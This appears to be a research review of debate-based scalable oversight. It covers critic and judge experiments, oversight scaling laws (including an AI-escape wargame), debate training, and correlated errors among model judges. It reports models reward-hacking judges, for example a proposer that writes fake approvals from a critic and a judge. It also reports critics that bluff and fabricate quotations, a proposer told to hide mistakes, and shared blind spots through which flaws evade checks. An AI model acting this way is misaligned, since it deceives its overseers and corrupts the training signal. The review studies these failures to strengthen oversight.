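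Macro-F1 also has a weakness, because a critic could raise it just by making an agreeable judge less agreeable. If half the answers are correct, a judge that accepts answers at random scores 0.5 if it accepts half of them, but about 0.4 if it accepts nine in ten. This probably isn't the main explanation for the gains here, because in the three pairs that benefited, judges endorsed wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, but rejected correct answers about as often as before. A judge that had merely become more suspicious would have rejected more correct answers too.

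Extra computing power doesn't seem to explain the gains either. On code, Elasky and colleagues replaced the single consultant with two independent ones. This added more advocacy but no independent check, and it didn't close the gap with debate.

### When the judge can use a critique

Every model in this experiment was better at checking answers than at producing them. Models that solved 60–74% of the problems scored 76–91% as checkers. This advantage was just as large in the two pairs where debate failed, so it doesn't guarantee that a critic will help.

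Elasky and colleagues found two other differences between the pairs. In the three that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge came within three points of the critic's macro-F1 after hearing it. In the other two, the critic was slightly worse than the judge (the gpt-oss pair) or only 0.7 points better (the small Qwen pair).

The pairs also differed in what the judge did with the critique. If a critic says that a program fails when the input list is empty, the judge can check the claim by tracing the program on an empty list, or it can summarize what each side said and decide which sounds more credible. The gpt-oss judge mostly checked answers for itself under consultancy, but mostly stopped once a critic was present.

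The judge's macro-F1 hardly changed, though, probably because its critic was no more accurate than the judge. Deferring to the critic would then replace the judge's mistakes with a similar number of the critic's.

Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. A judge that trusted a much better critic without checking would presumably have done well too, since these critics were mostly sincere and, when wrong, had usually missed flaws rather than invented them. Checking should matter much more against a critic that has learned to bluff, as the critic in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training experiment did.

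Five pairs are also very few, and Elasky and colleagues describe the pattern only as a hypothesis that fits their data. Both failures were on code, and two of the three successes were on harder puzzles with stronger models, so the cause could be some broader difference in ability.

They recommend measuring both conditions before using a critic to assign rewards. A developer would compare the critic's verdicts and the judge's unaided verdicts with the right answers, then read transcripts to see whether the judge does its own checking. The comparison requires an answer key, which research plans and policy advice don't have, so for those the developer would have to rely on an audit of a similar task.

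The answer key can also be wrong. When Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, another coding benchmark, the transcripts revealed mismatches between the problems' requirements and what their tests checked. The team then produced a corrected version of the benchmark.

### Why more rounds add little

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairs, a judge that saw only the answer and this statement gave the same verdict on 94–99% of questions as a judge that saw the full debate. In the 2024 experiments, cutting debates from three turns to one also made no significant difference.

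This conflicts with the theory, in which extra rounds let a weak judge settle a large dispute. But the theoretical protocols require each round to be narrower than the last, whereas these experiments used free-form debate, in which nothing makes the players divide a disagreement into smaller questions. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is about this kind of debate. A critic that has already named the failing input may have nothing useful to add, and if the judge couldn't follow the first explanation, a second at the same level of detail may not help.

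Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments are a partial exception, although they measured the accuracy of the selected answers, not of the judge. Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on coding problems and on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, but lowered it on mathematical proofs written in Lean. Debate also did better than giving the proposer the same amount of extra text to think in on code and puzzles, but did worse on the proofs.

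Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of taking one at random made no clear difference on any of these tasks. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small effect. Arcadia Alignment also noticed that critics with no private space to reason often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge no longer trusted them, so a correct objection did not always help, even when the judge could check it.

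Some researchers doubt that the critic should be an opponent. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, share the sceptics' concern that debate rewards persuasion. Elasky and colleagues' critic is already partly collaborative, since it is allowed to agree with the proposer, so their results are better evidence for an honest second opinion than for an adversarial critic.

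### Judges who start with the wrong answer

People judging a scientific or political question often have strong opinions about it, unlike the judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who were judging stories they hadn't read. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people across five experiments and arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably think that US policy in the 1970s was concerned only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims about that policy, in three turns of up to 100 words each. No text was hidden from the judge.

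The share of judges who chose the true claim rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant increase. Among judges who questioned a single consultant instead, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore corrected some false beliefs, but the judges ended up only a little more accurate than if they had guessed between the two claims.

Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debaters hadn't discussed. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after. The difference was not close to statistically significant (p = 1.0), so it is very weak evidence that the benefit carries over to related topics, as they say it does.

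Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of model judges. When Carro and colleagues didn't give the models a prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was just short of statistically significant. These models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters could teach them much less than they could teach the human judges. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' first condition, though they caution that their test doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned sides.

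Models can be more accurate judges than people. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman et al., 2025) found that models instructed to judge as people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for human judges.

Combining several people's verdicts helped in Carro and colleagues' experiment, where the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. None of their methods for combining model judges' verdicts significantly improved accuracy, even with larger panels. When copies of one model discussed a case, outnumbered judges switched to the majority's verdict more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even if the judge who was right had been more confident. In panels of different models, outnumbered judges switched more often when they were wrong.

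### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to defeat oversight, and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. If the Guard's rating is E<sub>G</sub> and the Houdini's is E<sub>H</sub>, the Guard's chance of winning is

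1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

Each model gets separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbots' replies. They assume that a model below some level of general ability can't play the game properly, and that a model above some higher level can't get any better at it, just as a perfect tic-tac-toe player can't improve. Between these levels, a model's rating in the game rises in a straight line with its general rating.

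The Guard's chance of success when the system it oversees has a general rating 400 points higher depends heavily on the game:

| Game | Guard's task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which side is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw planted in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

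All four rates fall further as the gap widens. Debate looks best because models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected debaters not to improve with rating, since they argue against each other. The researchers found similar trends on two other sets of questions, but on a fourth set, judges with higher ratings were hardly better either.

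The 51.7% is only 1.7 percentage points above chance. Engels and colleagues modelled their game on the 2024 debates, in which the judge chooses between two answers, so a judge who guessed at random would be right 50% of the time.

These success rates also assume the best available plan for *nested oversight*, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer, each point of general ability adds one point in both roles, and a Guard has a 300-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. These numbers are invented, but the calculation is theirs:

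| Steps | Guard's position at each step | Chance of success per step | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 points behind | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 100 points behind | 36% | 13% |
| 4 | 100 points ahead | 64% | 17% |
| 8 | 200 points ahead | 76% | 11% |

Smaller steps are safer individually, but there are more of them. Even the best plan in this example fails about five times in six.

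As the gap grows, the critic will more often know something the judge doesn't, which is Elasky and colleagues' first condition, but the judge will be less able to check it, which is their second. How much this matters depends on the objection. Gemini 3 Flash solved an eighth of the logic puzzles alone, but it benefited from a critic that solved five times as many. The critic could point out that the proposer's rule gave the wrong result for a particular grid, and a judge can check that without being able to find the right rule.

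Many objections can't be tested so easily. Michael and colleagues warn that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge to understand. A stronger critic then helps little, because the judge can't tell its sound objections from its unsound ones.

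## What happens when competing models are trained against a judge

The critics in the previous experiments were mostly sincere, because nobody had rewarded them for winning. Experiments that train critics with that reward can test whether they mostly learn to expose errors or to bluff.

Early evidence was mildly encouraging. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained a small Llama model to debate copies of itself about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. The model's win rate against versions from other stages of training rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became four percentage points more accurate. Consultants trained without an opponent also became more persuasive, but the judge became no more accurate. The consultants seem to have learned the quirks of one judge, because their success with it poorly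 predicted their success with another, whereas the debaters' success carried over almost perfectly.

Rebuttal probably contributed little to this. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as before. The judge was also almost as accurate when it read two opposing speeches whose writers hadn't seen each other's arguments (75%) as when it read full debates (77%). Arnesen and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so they couldn't test whether training improves the answers a model chooses to give.

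### A proposer, a critic and a frozen judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the first experiment in which debate training reduced reward hacking by a proposer that chose its own answers. One Gemini model played both roles in the debate before a weaker, frozen judge, which could solve about two thirds of the mathematics problems by itself. The proposer at first solved slightly fewer problems than the judge could, but soon solved more.

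Each debate had up to four steps:

1. The proposer reasons privately, then writes a solution and a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. In some runs, the proposer writes a short rebuttal.
4. The judge decides whether the original final answer is correct.

Kenton and colleagues did not use the correct answers in this training. They used them to measure the results and to train a separate model, which gives a rough estimate of how well a proposer could do with perfect feedback.

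| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The difference of two percentage points is small, and it is less certain than the reported 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak would suggest. That calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes it overconfident. It also compares the best point of each run, which favors runs that stay near their best for longer because they have more chances of a lucky high reading. There were only three runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with correct answers.

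The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. A developer with no answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so a method that keeps its gains is much safer to use than one that has to be stopped at the right moment.

Debate took longer to reach its peak. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value to keep two-player training stable, and they used half of each batch to train the critic.

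They tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 when every verdict is right and 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Here TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of incorrect answers that it accepts and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of those and 9 of the 30 incorrect ones. Its MCC is 0.61. If the proposer then learns to make all its answers look convincing, the judge might accept 69 correct answers and 27 incorrect ones. The proposer's average reward rises from 0.72 to 0.96 and the MCC drops to 0.20, although the number of correct answers is still 70.

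The real judge's MCC declined steadily when it worked alone. With a critic, it stayed stable for much longer.

### What the proposer learned

One of the transcripts illustrates the decline. A boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile during the day, one at a time, and the secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. By lunch, letter 8 has been typed. The proposer, trained without a critic, had to count the orders in which the secretary could type the remaining letters. It counted the 2<sup>7</sup> = 128 sets of earlier letters that might be left, and assumed that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others, or the secretary might have typed it before lunch.

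The proposer then reviewed its own solution in the voice of a critic who could find no flaws and a judge who called the logic clean. It added several remarks about being rewarded. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it. During this training, the judge's explanations became shallower and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

A proposer that faced a critic didn't develop these habits, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Inventing an endorsement from the critic presumably helps the proposer less when the real critic responds next.

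In another transcript, debate worked much as its supporters hope. The task was to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The proposer found a lower bound on one quantity and assumed the quantity could reach it. The critic objected, in under 100 words, that at this bound a cubic equation has one real root when it needs three, so no such numbers exist. The judge checked the objection and confirmed it, which was enough to reject the answer, although the judge then tried to solve the problem itself and failed.

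The critic also attacked correct solutions. In one case, it accused the proposer of contradicting itself about when three terms form a geometric sequence. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection. Kenton and colleagues chose these transcripts as illustrations, so we can't infer from them how often each kind of exchange occurred.

Simpler changes to the judge's task didn't help. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the proposer hacked the judge faster. When the proposer had to write in short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell further.

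### Weaker judges and instructions to mislead

A rebuttal made no difference with the ordinary judge, whose verdicts were already reliable without it, but it helped the weakened judge, which had to answer briefly and without reasoning first. The weakened judge's MCC and the proposer's accuracy both stayed highest with a critique and a rebuttal, were lower with a critique alone, and were lowest with no critic. With the rebuttal, the proposer was almost as accurate as one trained with the ordinary judge and a critique.

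The quality of the debate was less impressive. The critic fabricated quotations and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. The proposer also learned to use capitals in its rebuttals and to make accusations against the critic. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when it read both sides.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether training could overcome instructions to deceive. They told the proposer to hide a subtle mistake in its solution and give a wrong final answer. At first it obeyed, though often clumsily. In one case it wrote in its visible solution that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. It then learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because correct solutions were easier to defend. Its peak accuracy was close to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions.

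This happened with and without a critic, so the result is mainly evidence that rewards influence a model more than prompts do. The critic helped by keeping the judge accurate afterwards, as in the main experiment. Kenton and colleagues call this a fairly mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive during earlier training might be harder to correct than one that was only told to.

Rewards also outweighed good instructions. The usual prompt instructed the critic to put the truth first and to confirm sound solutions. Early in training it often confirmed them, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic prompted to make the strongest case against the proposer.

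### Why the critic needed a word limit

All these results come from games in which the critic had to be brief. Kenton and colleagues report that in preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They think that debate training with current models leads to judge hacking by default, unless the designers restrict the players.

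The three length limits tested for the visible critique gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit.

A short limit on critique length suits competition mathematics, where one sentence can often identify the mistake. It would suit a research plan much less well, since a critic might need several pages to explain why an assumption is unsafe. Kenton and colleagues worry that the limit may suppress some substantive critiques and let subtle flaws through.

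Finding a suitable limit is also harder when the correct answers are unknown. The team had them, so it could see accuracy collapse. Without them, a developer would still notice a critic that won nearly every debate, but might miss a milder imbalance. Testing the method on a similar task with known answers would help only if the judge had the same weaknesses on both tasks.

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty matters little in itself. Developers would deploy only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can act like a defence attorney who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may even lie if its attacks lead the proposer to give better answers. They concede that the critic fell short of this ideal when it wrote in capital letters and insisted that the judge had to find against the proposer.

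The analogy has two weaknesses. Courts punish attorneys who fabricate evidence, but this critic earned more reward when its fabrications worked. The same weights also produced both the proposer and the critic, so the model keeps what it learned from writing the critic's text even after that text is discarded. Paulus and colleagues trained separate attackers and defenders for much the same reason. Nobody has yet reported whether a proposer trained this way bluffs more outside debates.

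### Better answers from a less accurate judge

Kenton and colleagues discuss a similar, concurrent experiment by another team, which used Alibaba's Qwen3-30B model as both proposer and critic. The other team's results seem at first to contradict those of Kenton and colleagues. The proposer's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the hacking got worse as training went on.

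The problems again came from competition mathematics, and the weaker of two judges was a Llama model with eight billion parameters. With this judge, training through debate produced a more accurate proposer than training with the judge alone, but a less accurate one than training with correct answers. The critic learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate, in strong emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. A stronger judge, identical to the starting proposer, also came to reject more correct solutions, but more slowly. These results come from a single random seed, and the team had spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

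The proposer can improve while the judge gets worse, because a less accurate judge may still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Training usually compares several answers to the same question and favours those that score above the group's average, so a critic that lowers every score equally doesn't change which answers are favoured.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a proposer's answers are correct:

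| Stage | Judge accepts a correct answer | Judge accepts an incorrect answer | Judge accuracy | Extra reward for being correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the critic learns to bluff | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.4 |
| After | 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.2 |
| Critic wins every debate | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0 |

The proposer keeps learning in the second row, though from a weaker signal, and learns nothing in the third. If the critic then occasionally lost a debate for a reason unrelated to correctness, such as a solution too vague to attack easily, training would reward the proposer for that instead, and accuracy could fall. Something like this may have happened in the DeepMind runs without a word limit.

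The two experiments may therefore differ mainly in how far the critic got. The Qwen critic could write up to 768 tokens (several hundred words) in each turn, while the DeepMind critic could write at most 150. Kenton and colleagues point to another difference: the Qwen model could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why the team had restricted how much it could write. Its critic also had more reason to bluff because there were fewer wrong answers to attack.

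### The last word and one-sided rewards

In both experiments, admitting that a solution was correct cost the critic reward. The critic also had the advantage of moving second.

Having the last word increased this advantage. In the longer version of the Qwen experiment, the critic spoke, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke again. The critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer.

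The DeepMind rebuttal let the proposer speak last, and it helped the weakened judge. But it also gave that judge an extra argument from a much stronger model, so the improvement might have come from the added information. Having both players write closing statements at the same time would separate the effect of more information from the effect of speaking last, because both would get an extra turn and neither could reply to the other's statement.

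Changing the critic's reward is another option, but when Kenton and colleagues tried this by allowing draws in preliminary runs, the proposer did no better than one trained with the judge alone, or did worse.

They also tried rewarding the critic based on the correct answers, while keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether each solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones, but had trouble convincing the judge.

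Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Either would be a problem for debate, which relies on an honest player being able to correct the judge. The instructions may have made correction harder, because the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and a flawed solution can still end in the correct answer. A critic could therefore expose a real mistake without showing that the answer was wrong, and the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

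### Whether the critic has to be trained

Training the critic is expensive and teaches it to bluff. If a model that is only prompted to act as a critic works equally well, developers could avoid both problems.

Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N experiments suggest that it might. For each question, the group sampled 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This let the group vary how hard it optimized each player without generating new debates, but it took over 50,000 model calls and cost about $500 per question. Selecting more damaging critiques made no clear difference overall.

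The effect varied by problem. On five of ten coding problems, selecting stronger critiques made the chosen programs more accurate, because those critiques were better at identifying an input on which a program failed. On one problem it made them less accurate, because even the best critique identified no such input. Arcadia Alignment says the results don't settle whether optimizing the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

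Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In their preliminary runs, proposers trained against frozen critics did no better than proposers trained with the judge alone. They give no figures for these runs and don't say which models served as critics, so this is weaker evidence than their main result.

Several differences in method could explain the disagreement. Best-of-N can only choose among outputs the model already produces, and it treats each question separately. Reinforcement learning can gradually build behaviour that the starting model almost never shows, and it applies what worked on one question to others.

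This matters because exploits seem to transfer easily. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, a model rewarded for correct answers did much worse on new problems than on the ones it had practised. When the judge provided the reward, a model's gains carried over to new problems much better. They attribute this to the judge making similar errors on many questions, whereas each mathematics problem needs more specific skills. Under best-of-N, then, a proposer can't learn a general trick for defeating a fixed critic, nor can the critic learn a general bluff.

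The fixed critic in the best-of-N experiments also had an advantage because Arcadia Alignment scored each solution by averaging the judge's verdicts over a pool of critiques. A follow-up analysis separately measured the effects of averaging more critiques and selecting the harshest ones. Averaging helped a lot, but selection added very little except on coding problems with a rebuttal.

Averaging helps because a single critique may happen to be good or bad. Suppose a correct solution scores 0.1 higher than an incorrect one on average, but each solution's score varies between critiques with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the scores are normally distributed, the correct solution scores higher about 59% of the time with one critique each, and about 77% of the time with ten. A frozen critic that gives one critique per solution would lack this benefit. The loss should be smaller in training than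 in a one-off selection, though, because some of the noise cancels out over thousands of updates.

Shared weights may also have favoured the trained critic in the DeepMind experiment. The same model was both critic and proposer, so some of the proposer's improvement might have come from practising finding errors as a critic. Kenton and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that the two roles interfere with each other. A frozen critic would cause neither effect.

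### When something else checks the critique

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared trained and frozen critics directly, but used an external check instead of a judge's opinion to decide the winner. The critic names one possible flaw in an answer, such as a false statement in a biography or an input on which a program fails. The critic wins if the check confirms the flaw, and otherwise the proposer wins, so the critic gains nothing by inventing a flaw unless the check makes a mistake.

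On code, the frozen critic's success rate fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, and its tests became minor variations on earlier ones. The trained critic's rate stayed above 39%. The proposer's score on HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark, rose from 91.5% to 92.1% with the frozen critic and to 93.3% with the trained one. But HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference between those two final scores is two problems.

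The biographies give a more complicated picture:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Trained critic, random results from the check | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The proposer made fewer mistakes with a frozen critic, partly by saying less. With a trained critic, it gave almost four more correct facts and one more incorrect fact. Wu and colleagues consider the second result the real improvement. That seems right for most readers of a biography, though perhaps not for uses where any false statement is harmful.

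They also report that when a frozen critic flagged an error, it was soon wrong about 81% of the time, compared with about 60% for the trained critic late in training. They take this as a sign that the proposer had learned to evade the frozen critic. Some of the increase must instead come from the biographies having fewer errors for any critic to find.

The design depends on a working check. When the check returned random results, training left the biographies slightly less accurate than before (last row of the table). These experiments support training a critic when something reliable can test its claims. They provide much less evidence about training a critic that has to persuade a fallible judge, because training can also make that critic better at bluffing. Changing the rules of the debate doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models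 on prover–estimator debate, and the models fell into degenerate strategies.

### An experiment that could decide

The findings so far could all be true together. A fixed critic may be good enough until the proposer learns to get around it, which best-of-N may never give it the chance to do. Testing this would require several training runs that differ only in the critic:

| Critic | What the run would test |
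|---|---|
| None | When the proposer begins to hack the judge |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | Whether an ordinary second opinion is enough |
| The same, with several critiques averaged | Whether averaging explains the best-of-N result |
| Critic taken from the end of a debate run, then frozen | Whether a strong critic has to keep adapting |
| Critic trained alongside the proposer, with separate weights | What adaptation adds |
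| Critic trained alongside the proposer, with shared weights | Whether practice at criticism changes the proposer |

Each version should use the same judge, problems, word limit and number of proposer updates, and should be run with several random seeds. The critic should be better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, as it was in every pair of models that Elasky and colleagues found to benefit from debate. Training also has to continue well past the point where the proposer without a critic starts to decline, since a critic has little hacking to prevent before then.

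If the frozen copy protects accuracy for as long as the trained critic does, training the critic is probably unnecessary on those tasks. If the frozen copy stops protecting accuracy sooner, lasting protection depends on the critic continuing to adapt. For a developer, the most interesting critic to freeze is the one from the end of a debate run. If it keeps protecting accuracy, a team could train one critic, test it for fabricated claims on problems with known answers, and reuse it without rewarding it further for fooling the judge.

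## When competing systems share blind spots or cooperate

Rewarding a critic for exposing errors encourages it to report the flaws it notices, but doesn't guarantee that it will notice every kind of flaw. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that a model already shows at least occasionally, so a critic that never recognizes a certain kind of flaw never earns the reward that would teach it to look for that kind. Two systems can therefore make the same mistakes even when their rewards are directly opposed.

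Suppose a critic and a judge each miss 20% of flaws, and a flaw survives only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, 4% of flaws survive. If they always miss the same flaws, 20% survive. In general, the share that survives is 0.04 + 0.16ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation is 0.5, 12% survive, three times as many as with independent errors.

### How training seeks out the flaws that both miss

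Those percentages apply to the answers a proposer gives before training. Training then favours the answers that survive. In the simplest case, selection keeps every answer that passes scrutiny and discards the rest, and all correct answers pass:

| Correct answers before selection | Wrong answers after selection, independent errors | Wrong answers after selection, identical errors |
|---|---|---|
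| 50% | 4% | 17% |
| 10% | 26% | 64% |
| 2% | 66% | 91% |

Overlapping blind spots do the most damage in absolute terms on fairly hard questions, but on the hardest ones, most of the answers left are wrong even when errors are independent. In every case, the critic and judge miss all the wrong answers that remain. A developer who measured a 4% miss rate before training would badly overestimate how well the critic and judge can check the trained proposer. That average also doesn't reveal rare flaws that training can make common.

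Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, observed this kind of selection with panels of five reward models. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then trained each to predict the same human preferences. When they trained an assistant on the panel's combined score, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Combining the scores didn't prevent these changes because all five reward models gave higher scores to the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the outputs far from the preference data, where every reward model extrapolated in the same wrong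 way.

A shared blind spot can also make judges reject good answers. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes judges that rejected one kind of correct answer more often than others. The model trained on their verdicts learned to refuse questions with that kind of answer, even when it could answer them correctly. Using a jury of judges didn't remove the problem.

It is tempting to look for shared errors by checking where judges disagree, but this can't work. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's error into a part *c* that all judges share and a part *u* of its own. If these parts are independent, the average error of J judges has variance

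Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/J

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, and disagreement between judges depends only on *u*. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better. Afrin and Shihab prove that, without further assumptions, it is impossible to tell these cases apart from the judges' scores alone.

They also bound how much the winner of best-of-N selection can be overrated on average. With normally distributed errors of variance *v*, no systematic bias and N candidates, the bound is √(2*v* log N). For 32 candidates, it is 2.6 standard deviations of a single judge's error. With four judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound falls to 2.1, and adding more such judges cannot lower it below 1.9. With four independent judges, it would be 1.3.

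### How similar models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On a leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of accurate models from different companies.

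These figures measure whether two models make the *same* mistake when both are wrong, but the miss-rate calculation depends on how often both are wrong on the same item. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this overlap for judges choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference labels 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would. By a standard formula for correlated votes, the three judges provided about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

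Wrong labels could explain much of this result. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently made real mistakes on another 4%, each would appear to be about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46, even though their real mistakes were unrelated. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing up to 10% of the labels barely affected the correlation among ten weaker judges, but those judges made so many mistakes that label errors mattered much less.

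Errors also seem to become more alike as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a similarity measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, then by chance both would be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, κ is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives each option, so it also reflects how confident the models are.

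Goel and colleagues measured how similar the errors of 130 models were on two sets of questions, comparing each model with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models had more similar errors. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and question difficulty didn't explain much of it. Label errors probably didn't explain much of it either, because models of that generation still made many mistakes of their own. Goel and colleagues didn't establish the cause.

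Correlations between pairs can still understate how often a whole group fails. Suppose two groups each have three judges, every judge misses half of all flaws, and the errors of any two judges in a group are uncorrelated. In the first group, the third judge misses a flaw only when exactly one of the other two misses it, and always does so then, so the three never all miss the same flaw. In the second group, the third judge misses a flaw exactly when the other two both miss it or both catch it, so all three miss the same quarter of flaws.

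*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems (5.2%), while a statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, and any wrong answer in the key would also make every model appear to fail.

If every model in a group fails on the same 5% of problems, at least one model is right on each of the others, but a majority vote may not select its answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered 98.4% of questions correctly. The majority was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Debate may have an advantage here because one critic that finds the error may be able to explain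 it to the judge, even if the other fourteen miss it.

### Judges that favour models like themselves

Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge, without an answer key, free-text answers from 39 models. Judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. After controlling for the evaluated model's accuracy, it fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A large Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%).

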